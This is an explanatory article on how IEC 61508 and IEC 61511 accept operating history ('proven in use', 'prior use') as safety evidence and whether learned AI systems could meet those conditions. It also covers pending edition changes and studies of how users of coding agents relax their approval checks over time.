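# Proven-in-use claims in functional safety standards and whether AI systems could meet their conditions

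## Functional safety and the use of operating history as evidence

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. For example, a controller that shuts a valve when pressure rises has to act at the right moment, whereas a thick steel wall makes a chemical plant safer without having to act at all. The main international standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and last revised in 2010. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in general, and several industries have based their own standards on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants such as refineries.

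Functional safety standards normally require evidence of how engineers specified, designed and tested a safety component. Some also accept a record of the component working in service, which IEC 61508 calls "proven in use" and IEC 61511 calls "prior use". The purpose of the design evidence determines how good this record has to be and whether an AI system's record could ever be good enough.

### Safety functions and their targets

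A safety function is a specified action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a typical one for a vessel that separates gas from liquid. Sometimes the vessel's outlet valve closes when it should not, the mixture keeps flowing in, and the pressure rises towards the point where the vessel could burst and its contents explode. To prevent this, a transmitter measures the pressure, and a safety controller compares the reading with a limit and closes the inlet valve if the reading is above it. Engineers call this a high-pressure trip. Each time the trip has to act is called a demand.

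How reliable must the trip be? In the example the outlet valve closes by mistake once a year, and the plant can tolerate overpressure once in 1,000 years. Something has to cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve, which opens by itself under pressure, contributes a factor of 10, and the trip has to supply the remaining 100:

1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 per 1,000 years

The multiplication holds only if the relief valve and the trip fail independently of each other. Given that, the trip may suffer a dangerous failure, one that stops it from working when the vessel needs it, on no more than 1 demand in 100. (If the trip closes the inlet for no reason, the plant loses production, but nobody is in danger.)

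IEC 61508 sorts reliability targets for safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a function that faces a demand about once a year or less, each level limits the average probability of failure on demand. For a function that faces demands more often or works continuously, it limits the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
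|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

The vessel's figure of 1 in 100 is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter grade, SIL 2. In the right-hand column, SIL 2 allows one dangerous failure in roughly 100 to 1,000 years of continuous operation. Some industries leave out SIL 4 because they think nobody can realistically build and operate a function that reliable, though railway signalling depends on it.

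A SIL applies to a function rather than to a piece of electronics. It sets a numerical target, and a higher SIL also brings stricter rules on how people design, program, document and maintain everything that carries out the function. These extra rules are needed because a trip can fail in different ways.

### Random and systematic failures

Suppose the diaphragm in the pressure transmitter corrodes until the reading sticks. This is a random hardware failure, caused by physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular transmitter will fail, but records from a few thousand of them give a usable failure rate. Engineers can put that rate into a calculation, and if the result is too high, they can test the transmitter more often or install a second one beside it.

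A wrong pressure limit in the specification, or controller software that mishandles a signal that jumps out of range, causes systematic failures. The fault is present in every copy from the first day and produces the same failure whenever its triggering conditions recur. A spare controller of the same type does not help, because it has the same fault and fails at the same moment. Ladkin (2011) points out in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* that software does not corrode, so all its failures count as systematic.

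For systematic failures, the standards mostly rely on rules about development. According to Lundteigen, these rules are meant to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the SIL target. For hardware design, project management and step-by-step documentation are mandatory at every SIL, and the required rigour rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. The standard strongly advises dividing the system into small modules with clear interfaces, and a team that doesn't must explain why. Programmers should use languages whose compilers catch many mistakes, and at SIL 3 and 4 they should also run systematic checks on the error-prone parts of the language. Independent assessors then review the documents.

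The standard regulates how software is developed rather than how it performs because, according to Ladkin, software engineers do not know how to measure software failure rates at anything like the levels that safety requires. An assessor can confirm that a design review took place, but cannot derive from that a rate of one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The standard therefore requires good practice in the hope that it will produce good software, and Ladkin objects that nobody has reliably shown a causal link between the two. He was writing about the 2010 edition, which is still current, and his objection still seems fair. Process evidence describes who made a product and how, so the reader has to infer how the product will behave.

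### Letting a good record count

Developers have to produce this kind of evidence while they are designing the product. A transmitter that went on sale before the standard existed has none, and its maker cannot hold the reviews retroactively. Yet plant staff may have relied on that transmitter for many years and know its behavior far better than that of a newly certified replacement.

The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), a short guide from an industry group, starts from the problem of a user who wants to put a well-known instrument into a SIL-rated function when no one has assessed it against IEC 61508. The guide lists those likely to find an argument from past use attractive, namely users who must supply safety information on components already installed, users replacing old equipment, and designers of new plant who cannot find an assessed device that does the job.

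The argument is that development rules exist to ensure that dangerous systematic faults rarely cause failures in service. If an item has already met a great many demands in some service without failing dangerously, any such faults it contains must have triggers that seldom arise there. The user can therefore accept the item for that service without knowing much about how its makers developed it.

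Using operating history has a merit beyond convenience, because it is evidence about the product itself, which Ladkin finds missing from the process rules. According to Lundteigen, most industry standards assume that the products going into a safety system have either a certificate or documented evidence of proven use.

Estimating how fast diaphragms corrode from records of corroded diaphragms is ordinary statistics. A proven-in-use claim makes a bolder inference, using the same kind of record to draw conclusions about design faults that nobody has found and that may never have been triggered. The 61508 Association calls the requirements "very demanding". At a minimum, it wants a formal system for collecting failure data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, recorded hours of use, proof that the new application is clearly comparable, a history of firmware revisions, and evidence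 about the manufacturer's quality management. The last item means that even a proven-in-use claim requires some design-side evidence. Ladkin goes further and judges the conditions so strict that they make the standard's guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software".

### Why the precedent matters for AI

The debate over AI resembles one engineers had when programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many doubted that safety functions could use them because software was harder to inspect than hardwired relays, could contain faults that stayed hidden until particular conditions triggered them, and was easy to change. Over the following decade or so, the industry responded with the development rules that became IEC 61508.

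Those rules are hard to apply to a learned model. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all, and lists the properties that are hard to show. A model's specification is largely implicit in its training data, so reviewers have no explicit statement of correct behaviour to check it against. They also cannot read through its workings for design faults as they would read ordinary code. The model is too complex and opaque to verify completely, and training on incomplete data can lead to unexpected behaviour. The IEC and its sister body ISO published a technical report on AI in safety functions in 2024 and are turning it into a standard, but for now developers can provide little of the usual design evidence for a learned model.

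Records of use, however, accumulate far faster for AI systems than for valves. The vessel trip faces one demand a year. Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands for a programmer, doubled its number of users between January and mid-February 2026. Because design evidence is scarce and operating experience is abundant, people will naturally start to rely on the experience.

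Users of AI agents already treat operating history as evidence, at least informally. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users supervise the agent as they gain experience with it. At that time, the user had to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Anthropic has since replaced step-by-step approval with automated checks as the default on most plans, as described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

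This rise does not necessarily show complacency. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they had moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Part of the rise may only be people changing a default setting they disliked, and those who reach 750 sessions are users who liked the tool enough to stay. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, so some of the extra trust may well have been justified.

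It is harder to settle whether people in general relax their checks faster than the evidence warrants. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Between the reviewers' earliest and latest reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everybody. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, but they acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the agents' code was improving. Better code would account for most of the pattern, because it would lead to more approvals and fewer comments without changing how reviewers treat human authors.

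High stakes do not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The 65 who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm did this more often than the others for six of the seven types of action. The survey relied on volunteers' own reports and compared them at one point in time, so it cannot show that experience caused the habit. However, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed practitioners and found that familiarity with the agent is one of the things they consider when they grant it permission.

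Reasoning from "it has been fine so far" to "I can check less" resembles a proven-in-use argument without the documentation, although none of these people was making a safety claim and most were not building anything like a pressure trip. The agents also changed during this time. Anthropic released new models during the months it studied, and the makers of the main agents in Yu and colleagues' data updated them during 2025, so part of a user's long experience was with earlier versions.

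### What the argument depends on

An argument from operating history depends on five conditions, listed below. Ladkin explicitly states three of them for software: the same version throughout, the same operating conditions, and a perfect means of detecting failures.

- Failures must arise randomly enough in use for their past frequency to be a guide to their future frequency, even when a fixed design fault lies behind them.
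- There must be enough recorded use, in hours or in demands, to support the failure rate that the SIL calls for.
- The item must stay unchanged while the record accumulates and afterwards, which for an AI system means its whole configuration: model weights, instructions, tools, settings and serving software.
- The environment that produced the record must match the intended one, down to how often each kind of input turns up.
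- Somebody or something must detect and report every failure, because a failure that goes unnoticed enters the record as a success.

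## The proven-in-use route in IEC 61508

The seven parts of IEC 61508 share the title *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, so engineers refer to them by number. Part 2 contains the requirements for safety systems and their hardware, Part 3 contains those for software, and Part 7 gives an overview of techniques. The provisions on proven in use are scattered across these parts and fit together badly. To find out how much a software's operating record counts as evidence, a reader has to start in Part 3, follow a reference to Part 2, and then look up the statistics in Part 7.

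### Three routes for software that already exists

Suppose the team building the pressure trip wants to reuse a communications library that has been on the market for years. Clause 7.4.2.12 of Part 3 (2010 edition) offers three ways to justify this, called Routes 1S, 2S and 3S. The S refers to systematic failures, the only kind software has.

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a set of checklists for developers and assessors of safety software, describes each route. Software qualifies under Route 1S if its makers developed it according to IEC 61508 at the required SIL. If the software has a certificate, the assessor checks that the certificate covers the exact release the team will use, on the same kind of hardware. Route 2S is proven in use. Route 3S is an assessment of software whose makers followed another process, and the checklists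 present it as the option for software with too few operating hours for Route 2S.

Route 3S takes a lot of work. The team must specify what the library has to do in the trip as precisely as for any new safety software, and document a design that matches the specification. They must test the library systematically, review all of its code and identify every credible way it could fail. They must also deal with functions that the trip does not need, by removing, disabling or isolating them, or by testing extensively for interference. In doing this, the team produces much of the design evidence that the original makers did not.

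A team can also combine the routes. In the Association's example, an early release of a library has a long operating history and a good defect record, so the team accepts it under Route 2S as a baseline. The team then assesses the changes between that release and the current one under Route 3S, and develops all later changes under Route 1S. Whichever route the team takes, the library needs a safety manual that sets out its configuration, its known defects and the assumptions behind its safe use.

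For a learned model, the difficulties Lundteigen lists apply to both Routes 1S and 3S. Route 2S looks more promising because its main evidence is how the software has behaved.

### Route 2S and Route 2H

Part 2 also has two similarly named routes, 1H and 2H (H for hardware), which determine how much redundancy the hardware needs, for instance whether the trip needs one pressure transmitter or two. Under Route 1H, the required redundancy depends on what share of a component's failures are either harmless or detected by built-in diagnostics. Under Route 2H, engineers use failure-rate data from the field together with a minimum redundancy for each SIL.

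Routes 2S and 2H both rely on field records, and even specialists confuse them. Cristal Standards' *How Operational History Can Justify Safety Integrity Level Capability* (2026), an article by a functional safety consultant, equates proven in use with Route 2H. It presents clause 7.4.10 of Part 2 as a way to justify random hardware failure rates and says that proven in use is not an alternative to the requirements on systematic failures.

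The IEC gives the opposite explanation in a 2005 text, reproduced on the automation equipment maker Omron's help page *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software*. According to the IEC, proven in use can replace the design requirements that deal with the causes of systematic failures. It cannot replace the rules on hardware redundancy, the calculation of dangerous random failures, or the requirements for what the system does when it detects a fault. The heading of clause 7.4.10 in the IEC's 2025 draft of Part 2 confirms this, because it explicitly links the clause to systematic safety integrity and Route 2S.

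Suppose a plant has run 500 pressure transmitters for ten years and logged every failure. Under Route 2H, an engineer uses the log to estimate how often diaphragms corrode. Under Route 2S, the same log is used to argue that the transmitter's firmware is unlikely to contain a fault that this plant will trigger. If the maker replaced the firmware in year eight, the corrosion estimate still holds, but the argument about the firmware loses most of its support. Only Route 2S is relevant to AI systems, apart from the computers they run on.

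### What clause 7.4.10 requires

Route 2S requires the team to satisfy clause 7.4.10. The 2005 text on Omron's page follows the first edition, which numbered the conditions 7.4.7.6 to 7.4.7.12. The 2010 edition moved them to 7.4.10 without changing their substance.

The item must have restricted and clearly specified functionality, and the team may use only the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements. If a pressure transmitter also measures temperature but nobody at the plant ever used that reading, its record supports a claim about pressure alone. This condition suits single-purpose devices but suits general-purpose AI agents poorly, because people value those agents for doing tasks that nobody listed in advance.

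The operating history must be documented. For software, The 61508 Association says the supplier needs configuration records for the whole period and an auditable count of the copies in use. Licences sold in untraceable blocks do not count, because nobody can show that anyone ever ran the software. The team must also justify its assumptions about how much each copy runs. Suppose a supplier assumes that 10,000 customers who downloaded a library each run it for eight hours a day, which gives about 29 million hours in a year. If half of them never installed it, the true total is half that, and the claimed failure rate is too low by a factor of two.

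The previous conditions of use must be the same as the intended ones or "sufficiently close". The IEC's explanation gives no measure of closeness, so someone has to judge it case by case. If the conditions differ in any way, the team must assess the impact through both analysis and tests, and show that hidden systematic faults are still unlikely enough for the required SIL. Few plants are identical, so most claims will need this assessment.

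The impact analysis brings design knowledge back into an argument that was supposed to work without it. Suppose the pressure in the new vessel can rise twice as fast as in any vessel where the transmitter has been used before. The operating record contains no rise that fast, so it cannot show how the firmware would handle one. An engineer has to find out how the firmware samples and filters its signal or test it at the new speed, and a user who knows nothing about the product's internals can only test it.

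The route also requires adequate collection of failure data and a sufficient statistical basis for the claimed failure rate. The 61508 Association expects a database of faults reported from inside and outside the supplier, with an estimate of how many faults in the field go unreported. It also expects fault density to decline over time. This is a little awkward, since fault reports usually decline because somebody is fixing the faults, and each fix changes the software whose record the team relies on. A team that combines operating hours from several releases needs a quantitative argument for treating them as one.

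According to the IEC's explanation, the amount of evidence needed depends on the item's complexity, its contribution to reducing the risk, the consequences if it fails and the novelty of its design. A relay with a simple, familiar design therefore needs less evidence than a new digital controller, and a learned model would need a great deal because it is both complex and novel.

Finally, the checklists require the team to quantify the claim, with a confidence estimate, and compare the figure with the failure probabilities for the SIL. This is unusual in IEC 61508, which normally relies on its development rules instead. The introduction to IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", yet a Route 2S claim requires a figure for it. The words "in general" allow exceptions, and specialists disagree about when running software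 is one.

### From a hardware clause to separate rules for software

Using clause 7.4.10 for software raises a more basic problem. Part 3 deals only with software, and for Route 2S it refers to Part 2, whose scope excludes software. The checklists deal with this by having assessors treat a piece of software as if it were hardware. But the conditions of use for a valve are largely physical, such as temperature and vibration, while for software they are mainly the inputs, their order and timing, and whatever earlier inputs have left in memory.

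In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2013) reported that the German national committee responsible for the software part of the standard had concluded that the 2010 criteria were inappropriate. He added that many people on the IEC's maintenance teams were unhappy with the criteria in one way or another. One complaint was that a team could satisfy the 2010 conditions and still have a poor argument, and Ladkin wrote up a fictitious case to show how. The other was that the usual statistical method needed so much data that most people involved thought it implausible for companies to have enough of it, of the right quality, even for SIL 2.

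Ladkin also worried about what happens after approval. If a team qualifies software without an adequate operating record, a record will build up later, and people will cite it as proof that the original decision was right. He thought this later record would probably prove much less than they believed. The same could happen with an AI system that a company deploys on weak evidence and then defends by pointing to its lack of accidents.

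The German proposal followed within weeks. Members of the IEC maintenance team had met in Frankfurt in April 2013, and their chair, Audrey Canning, had asked the German members to draft replacement conditions. They finished about three pages of clauses on 4 July. *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013), a reply to Ladkin's announcement, quotes it in full. The proposal was meant to state explicitly when people can infer the future failure behaviour of software from its past behaviour with a given degree of confidence. The statistical properties of the future use must be identical to those of the recorded use, and the record must be truthful. Ladkin credited these conditions to four years of explanation from Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability.

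He had first hoped to describe software as a finite-state machine, a system whose present state and input together determine what it does next. The idea failed partly because ambiguous programming languages and compilers that rearrange code make the behaviour of real software less determinate than that of such a machine. There is also no mature statistical method for establishing, to a stated level of confidence, that a system observed from outside behaves like one. On Littlewood's suggestion he turned to Markov processes, in which the present state determines only the probabilities of what comes next.

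Andy Loebl of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who wrote the reply, had met the problem in practice. Between 2008 and 2010 he worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on a request from a company that wanted to use its software in new reactors. The company argued that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Many copies might have accumulated a great deal of experience in that time, but a single copy running continuously for fifty years accumulates only about 440,000 hours, and SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The company's argument also depends on whether anyone would have noticed and recorded a failure in, say, 1975.

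The German committee wanted its text to become an IEC technical specification and, if possible, part of the next edition of the standard, then tentatively scheduled for 2016. The IEC published a technical specification that year, TS 61508-3-1. It sets out explicit conditions for software and gives the exclusion of software from Part 2 as the reason. The IEC publishes a technical specification instead of a full standard when it cannot get enough support for a full standard or when the subject is still developing.

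The specification limits proven-in-use claims for software to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The Association's checklist for Route 2S covers every SIL, which implies that the Association reads the 2010 edition as setting no such limit. Part 3 itself gives some support for a limit, because its informal scale of rigour puts field trials on the lowest of three steps and suggests that step as the minimum only for SIL 1 and 2. The Association nevertheless recommends arguments from use at SIL 3 wherever possible, as one of several conditions for using its checklists at that level. The two positions are compatible if operating history at SIL 3 supports other evidence and does not replace it.

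Under the 2016 specification, the software also needs a description of its earlier use that meets Part 3's rules for a software safety requirements specification. Ordinary software with a good manual might come close, but a learned model would have trouble regardless of its record, because it has no explicit specification.

Two notes in IEC's specification concern the limits of any such record, and one of them is about hidden internal states. Suppose a controller counts the milliseconds since it was switched on, and the counter overflows after 49 days. Two controllers can receive the same inputs and behave differently because one has been running for a day and the other for seven weeks. If the plants in the record restarted their controllers every month, the fault never appeared. A team can therefore match all the recorded conditions and still encounter a fault that the record didn't show,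 so the specification further restricts the use of software with hidden internal states.

According to the other note, the demonstration could be difficult if the inputs include analogue data or a clock signal. This is presumably because such inputs hardly ever repeat. If a controller converts the pressure reading into one of 4,096 values, a run of ten readings has about 10³⁶ possible versions, and no plant will see more than a tiny fraction of them. The vessel trip, with its continuous pressure signal, is one of the difficult cases, as is almost any AI system that works with images, speech or free text.

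### Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 contains the standard's guidance on the statistics of operating history. It was drafted in the 1990s and appeared with the first edition of Part 7 in 2000. It relates the amount of failure-free use to the failure rate that a team may claim. The annex is "informative", which in standards language means that a team can comply with the standard without following it.

A Route 2S claim must have a sufficient statistical basis, but the explanation of what counts as sufficient is optional. Ladkin named Annex D as the committee's next task after the German proposal, and remarked that matching the statistics of past and future use was in some ways more than a team needed to qualify old software, and in other ways less.

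The revision took more than a decade. In IEC's draft of Part 7 (2025), the annex is still informative but has a new title, "Statistical evaluation techniques for in service software elements". One section covers the conditions under which operating history is an effective guide to future use, which the German committee had set out to make explicit. Other sections give examples of difficulties with statistical models of software and address the Route 2S claim directly. The list of changes in IEC's catalogue entry for Part 7 (2026) confirms that the revised annex, with new wording, explanations and examples, went forward to the final draft.

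### The third edition

The edition once planned for 2016 had still not appeared in mid-November 2026. National committees voted on the drafts between February and May 2025, with voting on Part 7 open from 14 February to 9 May and on Part 3 a week later. Part 7 missed the publication date of 7 September 2026 forecast in a European standards catalogue. According to the Albanian standards body's entry for Part 3, the final text was registered only on 1 June, and the final draft was due for circulation on 24 August.

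The final vote closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's catalogue entry for Part 3 (2026) still listed the document as in development then, as did the entries for Parts 1, 2 and 7. National committees can only accept or reject a text at this stage, so if they accepted it, the content should change little before publication. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. Until it is published, the 2010 edition applies alongside the 2016 specification.

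The main change to Route 2S is that the conditions of the 2016 specification move into the body of Part 3. Software will then have its own binding rules and no longer depend on a clause about hardware. Clause 7.4.10 seems to change little. It was still in the 2025 draft of Part 2, and the list of changes in IEC's entry for Part 2 (2026) does not mention proven in use.

The committee has also extended the software conditions to "systematic capability" 3 and 4. Systematic capability rates how well an element avoids and controls systematic faults, on a scale from 1 to 4 that matches the SILs. The extension appears to remove the SIL 2 limit, which is surprising because the German committee had started from the view that even SIL 2 needed more data than companies were likely to have. At SIL 4, a continuously operating function must average fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours,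 or roughly 11,000 years. Few suppliers will be able to show that from records, so the extension may make little practical difference unless the new requirements rely heavily on other evidence.

The new edition also gives usage history a role outside Route 2S. The draft of Part 3 has a binding annex on offline support tools, the programs engineers use to develop safety software, such as compilers. One section covers gaining confidence in a tool from its history of use. A coding agent that helps write a controller's software seems to be such a tool, though the annex was not written specifically for coding agents.

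The committee has mostly referred the question of AI as part of a safety function to other sources. According to the foreword to IEC's draft of Part 3, everything on artificial intelligence is limited to references to external guidance. The scope of IEC's draft of Part 1 (2025) is more specific and relies on three "software technology classes" from the technical report on AI that ISO and the IEC published in 2024. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody can yet identify sufficient methods for class III.

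According to that scope, the standard applies to class I, and to class II if the developers also meet the requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the companion document on AI. For class III, the draft says only that engineers can apply SILs to the computer hardware that runs the software. The draft of Part 3 is less clear because its scope lists all three classes under the words "does apply", and BSI, the British standards body, posted the same wording for public comment. Since the foreword to the same draft leaves AI to outside guidance, this looks more like a drafting error than a decision to include class III. IEC's entry for Part 1 (2026) confirms only that the scope still contains a clarification on AI.

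Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI, so even the narrower wording in Part 1 would allow more than the current standard. Developers of fairly simple learned components could attempt a Route 2S claim once they had met the extra requirements. A large language model probably belongs in class III, because engineers can specify and verify so little about it. If the published text follows the draft of Part 1, nobody will be able to make a Route 2S claim for such a model, however long its record.

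## Prior use in IEC 61511 and service history in other industries

If a plant's staff have run a safety device for years, IEC 61511 lets them use that experience to justify the device without waiting for the manufacturer to make a Route 2S claim. The rules are in clause 11.5 of Part 1, which the IEC published in 2003 and revised in 2016. They give experience less weight the more freely a user can program the device, and one item excludes artificial intelligence by name.

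### The operator's claim

In IEC 61511-1 (2003), "prior use" and "proven in use" both mean that a documented assessment has shown, from previous use of a component, that it is suitable for a safety system. In practice, the plant operator makes the prior-use claim, while manufacturers who want to claim that their devices are suitable for safety functions must use IEC 61508. The scope of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511-1, which GlobalSpec reproduces, keeps this division.

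The operator can pay a supplier or system integrator to do the assessment but, according to the 61508 Association, keeps overall responsibility. The safety device certifier exida warns that an operator is liable if investigators trace an accident to a device the operator chose without justification. *Proven in prior use* (Scharpf and Goble, 2008), also from exida, adds that investigators will expect the operator's assessment to be as rigorous as a certifier's. As a certifier, exida has an interest in saying this, but it is probably true.

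For SIL 1 to 3, the operator can either rely on prior use or choose a device developed under IEC 61508. For SIL 4, the device must comply with IEC 61508. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, operating experience can still supplement the design evidence at SIL 4. A plant may use a SIL 4 function only if engineers have explicitly demonstrated by analysis and testing that it meets its target, or if its components have both extensive operating experience and enough hardware failure data.

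To support a prior-use claim, the operator must consider the manufacturer's quality and configuration management, identify and specify the device adequately, show how it has performed in similar operating profiles and physical environments, and state the volume of experience. A more complex device or a stricter target calls for more detailed evidence.

Much of this evidence comes from the approved equipment lists that most plants already keep. *Approved equipment selection creates reliability* (BIC Magazine, 2017) describes how a device and its manufacturer earn a place on the list through good performance in service. Under the 2003 edition, such a list can support a claim if staff monitor it, add devices only after enough experience, remove those that perform badly, and record the process application where it matters. A place on the list shows that nobody has had reason to remove the device,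 which is weaker evidence than a record of how many hours it ran and how often it failed. The Association's minimum evidence therefore includes the failure database, hours of use and other records described earlier, along with a method for determining the device's integrity from the data and proof that staff regularly update and review the records.

The standard also counts experience outside safety functions. A pressure transmitter does the same job whether its reading goes to the ordinary process controller or to the trip, and a plant has many more transmitters in ordinary service. The standard extends this reasoning to valves, where it is less convincing. A control valve moves all day, while a trip valve may stay open for a year and then have to close at once. Years of experience with control valves are therefore weak evidence of whether a trip valve will stick.

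A manufacturer may have sold 100,000 transmitters without learning how most customers use them or whether those customers report failures. An operator with 500 knows what flows past each one and who maintains it, and can take a failed one apart. The operator also has less to prove, because its claim covers only its own service, while the manufacturer's must hold for every buyer who stays within the stated conditions. However, the operator knows little about the firmware or how it changes, so the evidence also includes the manufacturer's quality and configuration management.

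Clause 11.5 gives no figure for how much experience is enough. Scharpf and Goble use the figures from IEC 61508, which are 100,000 hours of use for SIL 1, 1 million for SIL 2 and 10 million for SIL 3, added up over all units of the same version. The operator must also show that staff detected and recorded every dangerous failure, so the plant's periodic tests have to be close to 100% effective.

A plant with 500 transmitters accumulates about 44 million hours in ten years, which is more than enough. Five programmable controllers at the same plant would accumulate about 440,000 hours in that time, less than half of what SIL 2 requires. Scharpf and Goble think operators can manage a prior-use claim for thermocouples and cables, and perhaps for transmitters. They expect more difficulty with valve assemblies, and call the task "a downright mess" for smart and programmable devices.

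### What the second edition changed

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 did not specify what happens to a prior-use claim when the device changes. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2 and what it means* (Derbyshire, 2016) quotes a new clause that requires the operator to identify each prior-use device by its revision number and put it under a change procedure. After any change to the device, the operator must evaluate how significant the change is and justify why the old evidence still holds.

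This rule is hard to meet for products that change often. As exida points out, by the time an operator has gathered enough data, the manufacturer may have changed the device or replaced it with a newer version. Someone then has to analyse how the new version can fail, which removes much of the convenience that made prior use attractive.

The 2016 edition is also stricter about failure data. According to *Changes in IEC 61511 edition 2* (Bratt, 2015), which a committee member wrote from the final draft, reliability data must be credible, traceable, documented and justified, and must come from similar devices in a similar operating environment. Engineers must also assess how uncertain the data are. The 2003 edition dealt with this mostly in a note, which called for a confidence level of at least 70% when a plant derives a failure rate from its own experience.

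The IEC later explained the changes in a technical report, IEC TR 61511-4 (2020). The report describes over-optimistic data as a common concern in safety system design, especially data that do not apply to the plant's environment. Good data can also go out of date, because maintenance and operating practices drift. Operators therefore have to keep collecting performance data after start-up, compare them periodically with the design assumptions, and correct any deviations. A prior-use device whose record worsens can lose its justification years after the plant approved it.

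The report also clarifies that under the 2016 edition, the operator must evaluate systems built to earlier standards, with at least a risk assessment and a check of each layer of protection. Many people took "grandfathering" to mean that they could leave these systems alone. The requirement applies even to a trip with twenty uneventful years of service, which may have faced very few demands in that time, and perhaps none of the kind it was installed for.

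According to the consultancy Kenexis, the 2003 edition of IEC 61511 let an operator reduce the required redundancy by one level for devices selected through prior use. A function that needed two transmitters could then use one, provided that users could adjust only process settings and that a password or jumper protected those settings. The 2016 edition removed this reduction and aligned its redundancy rules with Route 2H, the IEC 61508 route based on field failure rates.

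### From fixed programs to full programming languages

IEC 61511 sorts programmable devices by how much the user can program. A smart transmitter may contain thousands of lines of C, but the user can only adjust settings such as the measuring range, so it counts as a fixed-program device. Limited-variability devices let the user build a program from predefined functions. The usual example is a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer that plant engineers often program with diagrams resembling relay circuits. Full-variability languages, such as C++ and Java, let the user write almost any program.

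Prior use is easiest to claim for fixed-program devices and can reach SIL 3. Ed Marszal, president of Kenexis and a long-standing contributor to the American committee on process safety systems, explains the 2016 rules in the Kenexis podcast. A modern transmitter can have hundreds of settings, and the operator has to identify all those that could affect safety. Default settings are acceptable only if somebody has confirmed that they suit the application. Ideally, the experience should come from the same functions and settings that the safety function will use.

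At SIL 3 the operator must also assess whether previous use shows a low enough probability of dangerous failure, from systematic faults as well as random ones, and whether the manufacturer applied appropriate hardware and software standards. Marszal says any sign of a systematic failure in the record will probably rule the device out. The same software fault would be in every copy, so a second transmitter would give no protection against it.

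For limited-variability devices, prior use stops at SIL 2, and even SIL 1 requires substantial engineering. Suppose a plant wants to run the vessel trip on an ordinary controller. If the processor hangs, the outputs freeze in their last state and the inlet valve stays open while the pressure rises. The operator has to understand such failure modes and add protection against them. Marszal describes three measures that nearly every ordinary controller needs:

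- The program sends a pulse to an external timer on every cycle, and the timer cuts power to the field devices if the pulses stop.
- Each input goes to two separate channels, and the program shuts the plant down if they disagree.
- Each output is wired back to an input, so that the program can check whether the output really switched off.

A certified safety controller has these protections built in. Marszal expects the extra hardware and engineering to cost more than buying one, so he sees prior use for controllers mainly as a way to keep old installations.

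SIL 2 adds a formal assessment with eleven further items. For example, the program must check that its steps run in the right order and that its variables have plausible values. The system must also undergo dynamic testing, for which Marszal recommends building a second controller that changes all the inputs quickly while recording the outputs. He estimates that this takes hundreds of hours. The last item is documented fault insertion, which can mean short-circuiting parts of the controller to see whether it responds safely. He thinks 99% of control engineers could not do this.

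Marszal has done this assessment for only two companies. One had ordinary controllers on many offshore platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, where replacing the controllers during operation would have cost far more than the assessment. At SIL 2, operating history provides only a small part of the case, and most of the case consists of new tests and protective measures that would be useful even for a controller with no history.

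Full-variability devices, such as controllers that users program in a language like C++, have no prior-use route. Clause 11.5.6 requires them to comply with Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508, whatever their record. The clause gives no reason, but one possible reason is that the more freedom users have in programming a device, the weaker one user's experience is as evidence of how it will behave under another user's program.

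### What the limits mean for AI

One of the eleven items for controllers at SIL 2 is that the system does not use "artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". The committee wrote this in 2003 and kept it in 2016. Marszal thinks process plants do not currently need AI for safety functions, because engineers can define a plant's dangerous conditions well enough without it. He expects the committees to reconsider the ban within the next decade or so and replace it with requirements for AI.

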